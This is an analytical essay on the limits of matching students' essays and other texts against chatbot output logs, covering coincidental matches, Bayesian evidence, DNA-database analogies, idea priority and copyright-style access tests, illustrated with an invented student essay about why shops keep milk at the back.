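Asking narrow questions may help. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear, and those ordinary answers overstated what related papers had established. When Zyskind instead assembled the answers from the model's judgment and separate checks of each cited paper, the share that made it clear rose to 95%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues cut their judge's false alarms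 from 11.8% to 1.5% by giving it the claim-by-claim ratings.

Liu and colleagues also use a control that would suit a log search. They remove the true source from the collection and run the check again. If the judge still reports a copy, it was probably matching the topic.

### Fact-checks and plagiarised research

Fact-checkers already match ideas on a large scale. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a competition to match social media posts in many languages with claims that professionals have checked. The data contain 206,000 claims and 28,000 posts. A search succeeds if the right claim is among its top ten results (*Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, 2025). The typical error is to return fact-checks that are only loosely related, which *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System* (2025) filters out with a language model.

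Fact-checking avoids two problems that a log search has. Fact-checkers have already reduced each case to a short claim, so the level of detail is set. They also don't need to know where the person posting found the claim. A fact-check of the theory that shops hide the milk is just as useful if thousands of people thought of it independently, while the teacher needs to know where one student got her idea.

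Studies of plagiarised research come closer to the teacher's problem, although the copying goes the other way, from human papers to AI text. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts traced 12 of them to earlier papers whose authors confirmed the overlap, and another six to papers whose authors Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach. One document proposed a "resonance graph", its new name for a weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly items are connected). The rest of its method also matched a published paper step by step.

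Automated tools did much worse at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals and then tested several detectors:

| Method | Plagiarism detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the source | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the source | 51.3% |
| Turnitin, on 36 proposals | 0% |
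| OpenScholar, on 36 proposals | 0% |

Turnitin is a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar searches 45 million papers by embedding and keyword. Every proposal in this test was plagiarised, so the table has no false positive rates. The models are also old, and results from PAN 2026 suggest that search has improved a great deal since, at least for long texts.

The main lesson for a log search is that finding the source is harder than recognising it. New terminology can hide a source from a search even when the steps of the argument are unchanged. The experts' success doesn't apply to logs, because they knew their fields' literature and nobody has read a provider's log. A research method also has many specific steps to compare, while a chatbot's answer about milk has about three. The AI systems had kept most of the research methods' steps, which a person retelling something from memory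 often wouldn't.

### Does an idea have a fixed identity?

Researchers disagree about how far one can separate an idea from a particular telling of it. Rajendhran and colleagues treat ideas as what an author decided to say, including claims, events and their order, but not the words. On this view, an idea is definite enough to extract and compare. The cases in which authors recognised their own methods under new names support this view, and so does *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), which looks for ideas that have moved from one field to another. One of its authors checked 50 pairs of papers and agreed with the model judge on 92% of them. But that author could see the sentences in which one paper cited the other, and someone checking a student's essay against a chatbot's output is unlikely to have such a citation.

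Hatzel and colleagues did not adopt a single definition of story similarity, because many seem equally valid. Their annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When annotators marked which aspects had influenced them, agreement on the abstract theme was only 0.05, though partly because they ticked it almost every time. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise treat a text as having many valid descriptions. For example, a sentence about cavalry seizing the enemy's letters can be described both as soldiers stopping a message and as a dramatic event in a town square.

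Even the experts in the plagiarism study weren't always right about what counts as the same method. In four cases, the people whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

The milk idea supports both sides, depending on the level of detail. Most people would agree that A and B make the same claim in different words. But suppose two texts have the same idea whenever they share one main point. The student's retelling then matches A, because both mention the lorries, and G, because both mention the theory that shops hide the milk. If "the same idea" worked like ordinary identity, A and G would have to match too, yet they give rival explanations.

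An idea is therefore definite enough to search for once somebody has written it down at a particular level of detail. The teacher should write it down before she sees any results, because otherwise she could keep making it vaguer until something matched. The search should also list the points the two texts share, such as "both explain the milk's position by where the lorries unload", so she can judge how unusual they are.

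## How many matches are coincidences when common ideas recur across millions of conversations?

Coincidental matches become more likely as the log grows, because every stored output is another chance for an innocent text (one that doesn't derive from the log) to resemble something. Suppose an innocent text has a chance p of scoring above the threshold against any single entry, and the log has N entries. The text escapes all of them with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one coincidental match is

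1 − (1 − p)^N.

The largest log that Krishna and colleagues tested had 15 million entries. Their search had a false positive rate of 1%, which implies a p of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 1.5 billion. With the same threshold, a search of a billion entries would report matches for 49% of innocent texts. With 134 billion entries, the earlier estimate for one month of ChatGPT replies, an innocent text would have about 90 coincidental matches on average. To get back to a 1% false positive rate, the provider would need a threshold strict enough to make p almost 9,000 times smaller.

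This calculation treats all texts alike, but log entries cluster by topic. A chatbot has probably explained the position of the milk thousands of times but has never explained the drainage of one village's football pitch.

Suppose that 98% of innocent texts are on subjects so unusual that they never match anything. The other 2% are on popular subjects, and each has a 50% chance of a match in the log of 15 million. The false positive rate is again 1%. In a log of a billion entries, the popular 2% are almost certain to match and the rest still don't, so the rate is 2% instead of 49%. The 49% is therefore an upper limit, as long as the log grows by adding more of the same mix of outputs. But even when the average rate is low, a search of the larger log will almost certainly report an innocent student's essay if it is on a popular subject.

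### Fifteen million stored outputs

A provider can keep the false positive rate at 1% by raising the threshold as the log grows, and then the cost shows up as missed rewordings. Krishna and colleagues measured this with two logs of machine-written text, one in the style of old books and one in the style of Wikipedia. They left out entries shorter than 50 tokens, reworded 2,000 of the rest with DIPPER, and searched for them with BM25. The detection rates at a 1% false positive rate were:

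| Kind of text | 1 million entries | 15 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 90.0% | 80.4% |

Krishna and colleagues call these drops slight, which is fair for the books. But on the Wikipedia-style text, the share of rewordings that the search missed almost doubled, from 10.0% to 19.6%. If the detection rate there kept falling by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in entries, it would be about 66% at a billion entries and 48% at 134 billion. For books it would still be 94%. These are rough guesses, because nobody knows whether the trend is linear.

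Clustering probably explains the difference between the two kinds of text. Thousands of encyclopedia articles describe villages or footballers with the same sorts of facts in the same order, while passages from novels have less in common. Chatbot answers to everyday questions may be more like encyclopedia articles in this respect.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to find a formula for the false positive rate that accounts for how densely the log's embeddings are packed around a candidate, but they leave this for later work. Such a formula would allow a stricter threshold for the milk essay than for the football pitch essay.

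### Semantic collisions

Krishna and colleagues discuss the risk that a large log will fill with entries that mean the same thing, especially on popular topics. They call these "semantic collisions" and give four reasons for optimism. These reasons mostly hold for long passages, but most of them don't carry over to ideas.

Krishna and colleagues argue that long texts seldom coincide, because each additional sentence is another chance to differ. If two answers to a question agree on each sentence half the time, they will agree on all of ten sentences about once in a thousand cases. But an idea doesn't get longer when the text around it does. A 2,000-word essay and a single sentence can both contain the whole claim about the lorries. Krishna and colleagues also concede that detection may be impossible for tasks with few possible outputs, such as translating one sentence. The question "Why is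 the milk at the back?" also has few possible answers, if one counts explanations instead of wordings.

They also point out that the search uses only the closest entry. On a popular topic, the top ten entries may together cover everything in an essay that didn't come from the AI, but a single entry is much less likely to. This makes coincidental matches less likely for an essay that makes ten points, but not for a single idea, since one entry is enough to cover it.

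Another reason is that the best search tools count shared words as well as comparing meanings. People who arrive at the same meaning independently often word it differently, so counting shared words should remove many false matches between passages. A search for retold ideas can't rely on shared words, because a retelling may also share few words with its source, as the ladder of milk texts showed.

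Finally, they note that the search still finds every unaltered output in a large log. That doesn't prevent coincidental matches, and a retold idea is by definition altered.

### How often models repeat an idea

Language models repeat themselves a lot when many people ask the same question. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. It counted two answers as distinct only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names counted as one. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Some very small models gave more varied answers, and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. Although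 they all worked or studied at the same institution, their answers were more varied than those of most models.

Stories show the same pattern. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery. They then analysed 100 human stories and plot summaries alongside versions written by two models. Plot elements from one model's stories often reappeared in the other model's continuations, while those from the human stories rarely did.

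*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." For short outputs like this, a perfect similarity score doesn't prove which log the text came from.

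Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that those similarity scores exaggerate how often the ideas are the same. They compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, and 20% or 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

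That 20% is a serious problem for a log search. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the log contains ten answers to the same question, all with different ideas from the candidate's. If each has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold and the chances are independent, the search will report at least one false match 89% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because models wrote both texts in each pair, and a person's style would probably reduce the similarity. But it could also be higher, because a log would contain far more than ten answers to a popular question.

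Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some ideas dominate. They asked 15 more recent models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time was an extreme case. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers their labelling model could classify. They also point out that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and that nobody has measured how often people would choose it today.

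If a log contained a million of those time metaphors, a person who independently compared time to a river would match about 805,000 of them. But a log full of repeated ideas also has less variety, so an unusual human idea is less likely to match anything in it. The plots written by people in Xu and colleagues' study suggest that many human ideas are unusual in this way.

### False hits in semantic caches

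Some companies already run a very similar search in a *semantic cache*, which saves money by reusing the stored answer to an earlier question when a new one looks similar enough. For example, "What is the capital of Canada?" can get the answer to "Which city is Canada's capital?" The search works like an embedding search of an output log, except that it compares questions instead of answers. Researchers have measured its mistakes. A false hit is a match whose stored answer is wrong for the new question.

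*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai et al., 2025) tested GPTCache, an open-source program that uses one similarity threshold for all prompts. On 45,000 prompts, the similarity scores of right and wrong hits overlapped heavily, so no single threshold could separate them. The error rate also rose as the cache filled, as expected from the coincidence formula. It rose even with a threshold of 0.99 in a test on 60,000 real chatbot prompts.

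Other measurements vary widely. In *MeanCache* (2024), researchers submitted 700 questions that had no true match in the cache. GPTCache returned an old answer to 233 of them, and the paper's own system did so for 89. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a test in which prompts had the same form but different contents, and all of GPTCache's hits were wrong. By contrast, *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports that more than 97% of hits were right at a threshold of 0.8. That system reused an answer for up to 68.8% of questions, so its test presumably contained many real repeats, and when most questions have a true match, most hits will be right even if the search is imprecise.

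Questions and single ideas are both short, so the results from caches are probably a better guide to idea matching than to passage matching.

Schroeder and colleagues' remedy is to learn a separate threshold for each stored question. Their program estimates the chance that a hit is right as

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))),

where s is the similarity, t is the score at which that entry's hits are right half the time, and γ controls how quickly the chance rises around t. With γ = 50 and a similarity of 0.90, the chance is 99% for an entry with t = 0.80, but only 8% for one with t = 0.95. In their tests, this approach produced up to six times fewer errors than a fixed threshold, and up to twice as many hits.

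An output-log search could also use stricter thresholds for subjects with many similar entries. But the cache adjusts its thresholds by sending the new question to the model and checking whether the old answer would have been good enough. A provider can't check its matches this way, because a new answer from the model wouldn't show where the student got the idea in her essay.

A cache can also have a language model check each hit. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that the checking model makes mistakes of its own and slows down replies, though the delay wouldn't matter to a teacher.

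### What DNA databases show

Forensic scientists have worked on coincidental matches for decades, because police search large databases of offenders' DNA. A DNA profile records which variants a person has at several places in the genome, called loci. In *The rarity of DNA profiles*, Weir (2007) discusses two people in an Arizona database of 65,493 whose profiles matched at nine of 13 loci, although the estimated probability of that nine-locus profile was one in 754 million.

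The discovery is an example of the birthday problem: in a group of 23 people, the odds are better than even that two share a birthday. What matters is the number of pairs, which is 253 for 23 people and more than two billion for the Arizona database. If n profiles each have probability P, the chance that at least two of them match is roughly

1 − e^(−n²P/2),

which gives 94% for Arizona. The chance that one particular new profile would match somebody in the database by coincidence is far smaller, about one in 11,500.

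A teacher who submits a single essay is in the second situation. A school system that submits every essay is closer to the first, since it makes an enormous number of comparisons. With a 1% false positive rate, a million innocent essays would produce 10,000 coincidental matches.

Weir also shows how much clustering raises the chance of a coincidental match. With a cautious allowance for shared ancestry, the probability that two unrelated people match at all 13 loci is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For full siblings it is 5 × 10⁻⁶, 250 million times higher. Answers to the same question are a bit like siblings, and a log can contain thousands of them.

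Statisticians have also asked how much a match is worth when it comes from searching a whole database instead of testing one suspect. They usually measure this with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the match if the suspect is the source divided by its probability if somebody else is. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) presents one solution, dividing the single-suspect ratio by the number of profiles in the database. This resembles the coincidence formula, because the chance of a coincidental match is close to N × p when p is small.

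*Forensic identification* (2012) agrees that enlarging a database can make a unique match less valuable, but adds that if the police find one match and then add more profiles without finding another, the match becomes stronger evidence, because they have ruled out other people. Ruling out other entries in a log helps less to show that a student borrowed anything, because an innocent essay has no source in the log, whereas a bloodstain must have come from somebody.

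DNA evidence has two other advantages over matching ideas. A profile from a crime scene doesn't change the way an idea does when people retell it. Scientists can also estimate how rare a profile is from how common its variants are in the population, but there is no comparable table of how common ideas are.

### How much a match is worth

The false positive rate is not the chance that a reported essay is innocent, and confusing the two is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. To get from one to the other, Weir uses Bayes' rule:

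posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

For a log search, the prior odds come from the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. With 80% detection and 1% false positives, the ratio is 80. If 5% of the submitted essays derive from the log, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives posterior odds of 80 to 19, so about 81% of matches are correct.

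The last column of this table uses a detection rate of 10%, which is within the range guessed earlier for retellings from memory:

| Base rate | Match is right, 80% detection | Match is right, 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 5% | 81% | 34% |
| 1% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 1% |

The base rate depends on which texts people search for. If a teacher searches only for essays that already look suspicious, the base rate might be 50%, and a match would be strong evidence. If a university searches for everything its staff and students have ever written, including work from before they used chatbots, it could be well below 1%.

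All these figures assume a 1% false positive rate for the essay in question. If the provider left the threshold unchanged while its log grew to a billion entries, the rate could be as high as 49%. Even a search that caught every borrowed essay would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and at a 5% base rate, only one match in ten would be right. Krishna and colleagues think even 1% is probably too high for practical use. Searching several companies' logs raises the overall rate further, because each log adds its own false positives.

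When detection is poor, the absence of a match is weak evidence that an essay did not derive from the log. If 5% of essays derive from the log and the search detects 10% of those, an essay with no match still has a 4.6% chance of deriving from it.

### Giving rare ideas more weight

Likelihood ratios also show how much extra weight a match on an unusual idea deserves. The ratio for a shared point is the share of borrowers who would keep it, divided by the share of independent writers who would include it anyway. Here are some invented figures for the milk essay, with a 5% base rate:

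| Shared point | Borrowers who keep it | Independent writers who include it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the essay is borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lorries unload at the back | 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| Staff want a short trip to the cooler | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |
| Milk may travel no more than 11 metres | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 99% |

The made-up 11-metre rule is strong evidence even though most borrowers would forget it. The teacher could multiply the ratios for several shared points only if the points are independent. The lorries and the short trip to the cooler aren't independent, because anyone who thinks of one is likely to think of the other.

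Xu and colleagues measure rarity automatically with what they call the *Sui Generis* score. For each segment of a story, they have a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point and use GPT-4 to count how many contain a similar event. They convert each share p to −ln p, then average these values, giving more weight to continuations that started earlier. If half the continuations contain the event, −ln p is 0.69, and if only one in 20 does, it is 3.0. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of surprise. GPT-4's decisions about whether two plot segments were similar had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, compared with 0.50 for embeddings.

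The score is much less reliable for very rare ideas, which matter most here. If no continuation contains the event, −ln p is infinite, and the scores in the paper's example stop at 13.82, which corresponds to one in a million. But an event missing from 20 samples could still have a true frequency as high as 14%. Xu and colleagues ran into this limit with a story that GPT-4 wrote by choosing the most unusual of 100 options at each step. The story scored as well as human stories when they used 20 continuations, but 6.4 points lower than the human story for the same prompt when they used 100.

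Cost is another obstacle, since scoring a 500-word story took 910 model calls, or about $7. A provider could avoid most of this cost by counting how often an idea already appears in its log. For popular questions, the log would provide a much larger sample than 100.

However, both methods measure how often the model produces an idea, while the table requires the rate among people. Prompts that led GPT-4 to write unoriginal stories tended to have the same effect on human writers, but the correlation of 0.48 is too weak to support an accusation, especially since half of the policemen in GPT-4's stories recommended the second left.

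### Counting the matches

The number of close matches also helps show how common an idea is. If 40,000 stored outputs match the student's paragraph equally well, the search can't identify which of them she read, if any.

A simple calculation shows how to use the count. Suppose coincidence alone would produce λ matches on average, following a Poisson distribution (the usual one for rare, independent events). If the text derives from one entry, the search finds that entry with probability d, on top of the coincidences. The likelihood ratio for k matches is then

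1 − d + d × k/λ.

With d = 0.8, finding one match when 0.01 are expected by coincidence gives a ratio of about 80, as before. Finding 100 matches when 100 are expected by coincidence gives a ratio of exactly 1, so those matches provide no evidence.

This only works if λ is right for the idea being searched. A provider that used the average of 0.01 for every text would get a ratio of 80,000 for an essay with 1,000 matches, even though that many matches suggests λ was far too low. The count can also mislead if 30 students in a class ask the chatbot the same question, because the log will contain 30 similar answers and any of them could be a real source. To see how common the idea is, the provider should count matches from before the teacher set the assignment.

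### Comparing with older texts

The best way to estimate the coincidence rate is to search the same log for human texts that can't have come from it. If the teacher has 200 essays on shop design from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, every match they produce is a coincidence. If 30 of them match, the false positive rate for this assignment is 15% rather than 1%. If the search also detects 80% of the essays that do derive from the log, the likelihood ratio is 5.3, and at a 5% base rate only 22% of matches would be correct.

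These control texts would also provide the missing column for the rarity table. If 60 of the 200 old essays mention the lorries, about 30% of independent writers do. Measuring very low rates takes more essays. The teacher would have to check about 300 and find no matches to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%.

Researchers already use older texts in this way. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT's release to compare human writing with machine rewrites of it. New human texts are much harder to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers for three prompts, but abandoned the results because they suspected language models had written most of them.

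Old essays are an imperfect control. Sourati and colleagues found that the range of writing styles in Reddit stories, local news and research papers narrowed after ChatGPT's release. If the range of ideas has narrowed too, innocent essays today may resemble chatbot answers more than those from 2019 did, and a false positive rate measured on the old essays would be too low. The rate could also be too high if the model was trained on some of the old essays and now repeats their ideas.

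## Does a match show that the AI said it first?

A match shows that a text resembles a stored output, but not that the AI said it first. The log gives the output's date. Even if the resemblance isn't an accident of scoring and the output is older than the text, there are four possible explanations, and the person took the idea from the AI in only one of them.

| Explanation | What the log would contain | What separates it from the others |
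|---|---|---|
| The person took the idea from the output | An output older than the person's text, after a prompt that doesn't mention the idea | Evidence that the person saw the output |
| The user supplied the idea and the model restated it | The idea in the prompt, an uploaded file or an earlier message | A reading of the whole conversation |
| The person and the model both drew on an older human source | A prompt without the idea, and often similar outputs to unrelated users | A text older than both, which each could have drawn on |
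| The person and the model arrived at it independently | A prompt without the idea, and usually an output that went to somebody else | No sign that the person saw the output, and no older source after a thorough search |

These can overlap, as with the lorry explanation, which the student took from the chatbot although people had thought of it first.

Suppose the student's essay on shop design, which she handed in on 10 March 2026, supports the lorry theory with an argument that is new to her teacher. She argues that corner shops keep their milk near the door because their deliveries come in that way. The search finds the same argument in an answer the chatbot wrote at 16:20 on 3 March, eight minutes after its first answer about milk.

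### Reading the prompt

It makes sense to check the prompt first, because it is often already in the log and reading it can settle the question in a minute. Krishna and colleagues' search compares the candidate text only with outputs, so the score is the same whether the model came up with the idea or repeated it from the prompt. Somebody has to read the logged conversation from the beginning, since the user may have mentioned the idea twenty messages earlier or in an uploaded file. To protect users' privacy, Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers answer searches with only a yes or a no. The provider would then have to make this check for the teacher.

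At 16:20 the student told the chatbot, "But the shop on my corner has its milk right by the door." The chatbot replied that the driver probably carries the crates in through that door. The essay and the output both say where the corner shop keeps its milk and why. The student supplied the location herself, so only the explanation can have come from the model.

Some prompts are harder to judge. If she had asked, "Is it something to do with deliveries?", she would have supplied half of the explanation too.

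Prompts are important evidence because people often give chatbots existing text to work on. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a model to classify about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. About two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to text the user provided, such as editing or translation. In the Harvard Gazette (2025), David Deming, one of the researchers, gives the examples of cutting 1,000 words to 800 and translating a text into Farsi.

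Writing requests had fallen to 24% of messages by the end of the study, when users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day. If two-thirds of those requests still concerned existing text, that makes roughly 420 million a day. A log of the replies therefore holds a great deal of human writing in lightly altered form, although some replies, such as a critique of an article, may quote little of the user's text.

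An author's own work can match the log. Suppose a novelist pastes a chapter into a chatbot in January, asks it to correct the punctuation, and publishes the book in October. A search will find an output nine months older than the book and almost identical to the chapter. Scores are higher when the model changes less, so the strongest matches may be the ones where the AI contributed least. The provider can guard against this by also comparing the published text with the prompt. If the chapter resembles the prompt at least as closely as it resembles the output, the model was probably not its source.

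The prompt doesn't prove who wrote the text. The user may have pasted in a friend's essay or a passage from another company's model. Someone could also plant such entries in the logs to make it look as if another person had copied from the AI.

### Finding the earliest date

The ordinary search returns the closest match, which may not be the earliest. To find out when an idea first appeared in the log, the provider has to list all entries above the threshold and sort them by date.

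If the search is imprecise, the oldest entry on that list is likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 entries pass the threshold, but only 100 of them contain the corner-shop argument. If the right and wrong entries are spread over time in the same way, there is a 90% chance that the oldest is wrong. Starting from the oldest, a person would have to read about ten entries, on average, to reach one that contains the argument.

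The next step is to look for the idea in public sources, such as books, forum posts and web pages. The date on a web page isn't always reliable, because the owner can change the text without changing the date. A copy that a web archive saved at the time is better evidence.

In the invented case, the oldest log entry with the corner-shop argument is from a conversation with a stranger on 14 November 2024. The oldest public version is a grocer's blog post from 6 June 2021, so the chatbot's answer to the student did not make the argument first.

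The blog post may not be the first either. Let t₀ be the date when the idea arose, and let t₁ to tₙ be the dates of all the texts found that contain it. Nobody can write an idea down before anyone has had it, so

t₀ ≤ min(t₁, …, tₙ).

The earliest date found is only an upper bound on when the idea or wording first appeared. Even a very long search that finds nothing older can't show that the AI said it first, because a single older text found later would show that it didn't.

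The true date may be much earlier than the bound, because people mention most ideas only in conversation or private notes. An older output may also be in another provider's log. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that scientists have often even published a finding that nobody noticed until someone else made it again. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist. Many of his discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other people had to make them again.

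The same bound applies to the student. Her essay is from 10 March, but she may have had the idea long before. If she had messaged a friend about corner shops and deliveries on 1 March, she couldn't have got the idea from an answer the chatbot wrote two days later. Her drafts and messages are therefore worth collecting before anyone accuses her. In this case, her word processor's version history shows that she added the paragraph on 5 March.

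### Searching the training data and older archives

A model can recite some famous texts from memory. Krishna and colleagues give the example of Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. If a user asks for the speech and the model recites it, the speech goes into the log, and the search will report a match for anyone who later quotes it. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the model's training data. A passage found in both the log and the training data is probably human writing that the model memorised.

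Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a program that searches training data on this scale. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data. One of these models learned from 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The program takes a text that the model has written and traces it in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the text that also occur word for word in the training data.
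2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each of these.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the output together as the query.

The first step is fast because the researchers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase then works like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. The program took 4.5 seconds on average for outputs of about 458 tokens.

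For the second step, it multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in a stretch:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose "refrigerated" makes up one in a million of all words, "lorries" one in two million and "unload" one in 100,000. Multiplying these frequencies gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The phrase "at the back of the" has more words, but they are so common that its product might be around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The program would therefore choose the three words about lorries.

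This would catch the Gettysburg Address, but it would miss an idea the model had reworded. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also warn that a document shouldn't count as the cause of an output merely because the two share a phrase. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance to the output at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

To search its training data for ideas, a provider would need embeddings of that data. Splitting 4.6 trillion tokens into chunks of 500 would give about 9 billion chunks, whose embeddings would take up about 38 TB at 4 kilobytes each. That is much less than the 550 TB estimated earlier for the embeddings of one month of ChatGPT replies, so a provider that can search its log can probably do this too. The bigger obstacle is that most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a search was thorough.

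A human source can reach a model through search as well as through training data. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to consider only papers available by April 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ends. That rule makes sense for a model working from memory, but the program that wrote most of the research documents also looked up papers with an academic search engine before Claude proposed anything. Many chatbots now search the web too, so the provider should record the pages the model retrieved for each answer.

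It also matters whether people are looking for a source. In an earlier study, experts judged proposals from the same kind of program to be more original than proposals by human researchers. Its authors published four of the AI's proposals as examples. Gupta and Pruthi's experts, who were told to presume plagiarism, traced two of the four to earlier work, whose authors agreed. An idea may therefore seem new to a teacher only because she hasn't looked for its source.

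Older archives are worth searching even if the model never trained on them, because the student could have read something there. In the invented case, the training data contains the grocer's blog post, and a library's scanned collection includes a trade magazine from May 1974 that makes the corner-shop argument. The AI clearly wasn't the first to make it, but nobody can tell from these texts whether the model got the argument from the blog post, got it from some other text, or worked it out by combining facts about corner shops and deliveries.

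### Could the person have seen the output?

The argument is at least fifty years old, but the student may still have got it from the chatbot. The remaining check is whether she had the opportunity to do so.

Copyright courts in the United States have long made this inference. People rarely witness the copying, so the person suing usually has to show that the other side had *access* to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and that the two works are similar.

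Two music cases show why both parts matter. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". The older song had been a number one hit in the United States, so it was easy to believe that Harrison had heard it. In 1984 an appeals court rejected Ronald Selle's claim that the Bee Gees had copied his song in "How Deep Is Your Love", although a jury had found in his favor. Selle had performed his song only a few times around Chicago and sent it to some publishers, and there was no good evidence that it had reached the Bee Gees.

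A chatbot's answer is much closer to Selle's song than to a hit record, because normally only the person who asked for it sees it. So the most useful thing to know is which account received the output. If the match is in a stranger's account, the student is very unlikely to have read the output unless the stranger published it or passed it on.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much this matters. In the earlier example, a match on a very unusual detail raised the chance of borrowing from 5% to 99%. Starting from 5% may be reasonable if the output is in the student's own account. But if the output went to a stranger and the chance that she borrowed from it starts at one in a million, the same match raises that chance to only 0.2%. She could still have received a similar answer herself, but if she used the same provider and it keeps all its outputs, that answer should be in the log too.

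Courts can infer access from similarity alone if the works are so strikingly similar that independent creation is practically impossible. Someone searching the logs could reasonably make the same inference from a long word-for-word match, after ruling out a common source, but not from a retold idea, because the resemblance is much looser.

The comparison with copyright is limited because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so repeating an argument about corner shops isn't infringement. The access test is useful here as a rule of evidence, but whether the borrowing was wrong depends on the school's rules.

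If the teacher asks, the student may sincerely but mistakenly say that she thought of the corner-shop explanation herself. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people produced ideas and elaborations of them, with or without AI, and had to recall whether each had come from themselves or the AI. If they had used AI only for the idea, their odds of correctly attributing the elaboration were 65% lower than if they hadn't used AI at all. For example, that would reduce an accuracy of 90% to about 76%. They also overestimated their accuracy for ideas by 12%.

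The output is in her own account, and she added the paragraph two days after receiving it. She most likely took the explanation from the chatbot, after making the observation about her corner shop herself. The AI repeated an argument that somebody had published by 1974.

Her classmate's essay makes the same argument and matches the same output. But the output can't be his source, because his draft from 2 March already contains the paragraph and the output didn't exist yet. He also had what he needed to work out the explanation alone, since his father, a dairy driver, carries crates through the front doors of corner shops every morning.

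### When two people have the same idea

Merton would not have found the classmate's case surprising. He writes that the history of science contains thousands of similar discoveries by people working independently, and cites a list of about 150 that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. He argues that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He adds that this theory is itself an example, since people had repeatedly come up with it for centuries.

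A school assignment creates these conditions on a small scale. Thirty students think about the same question in the same week, after the same lessons. If several make the corner-shop argument, that is some evidence that it was easy to reach from what they had learned, but they may also have talked to each other or used the same chatbot.

Merton's examples show that two people can independently have the same unusual idea, but not how often this happens. As he notes, we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. We therefore can't use his examples to estimate the coincidence rate for a log search. Searching texts written before chatbots existed is a better way to estimate it.

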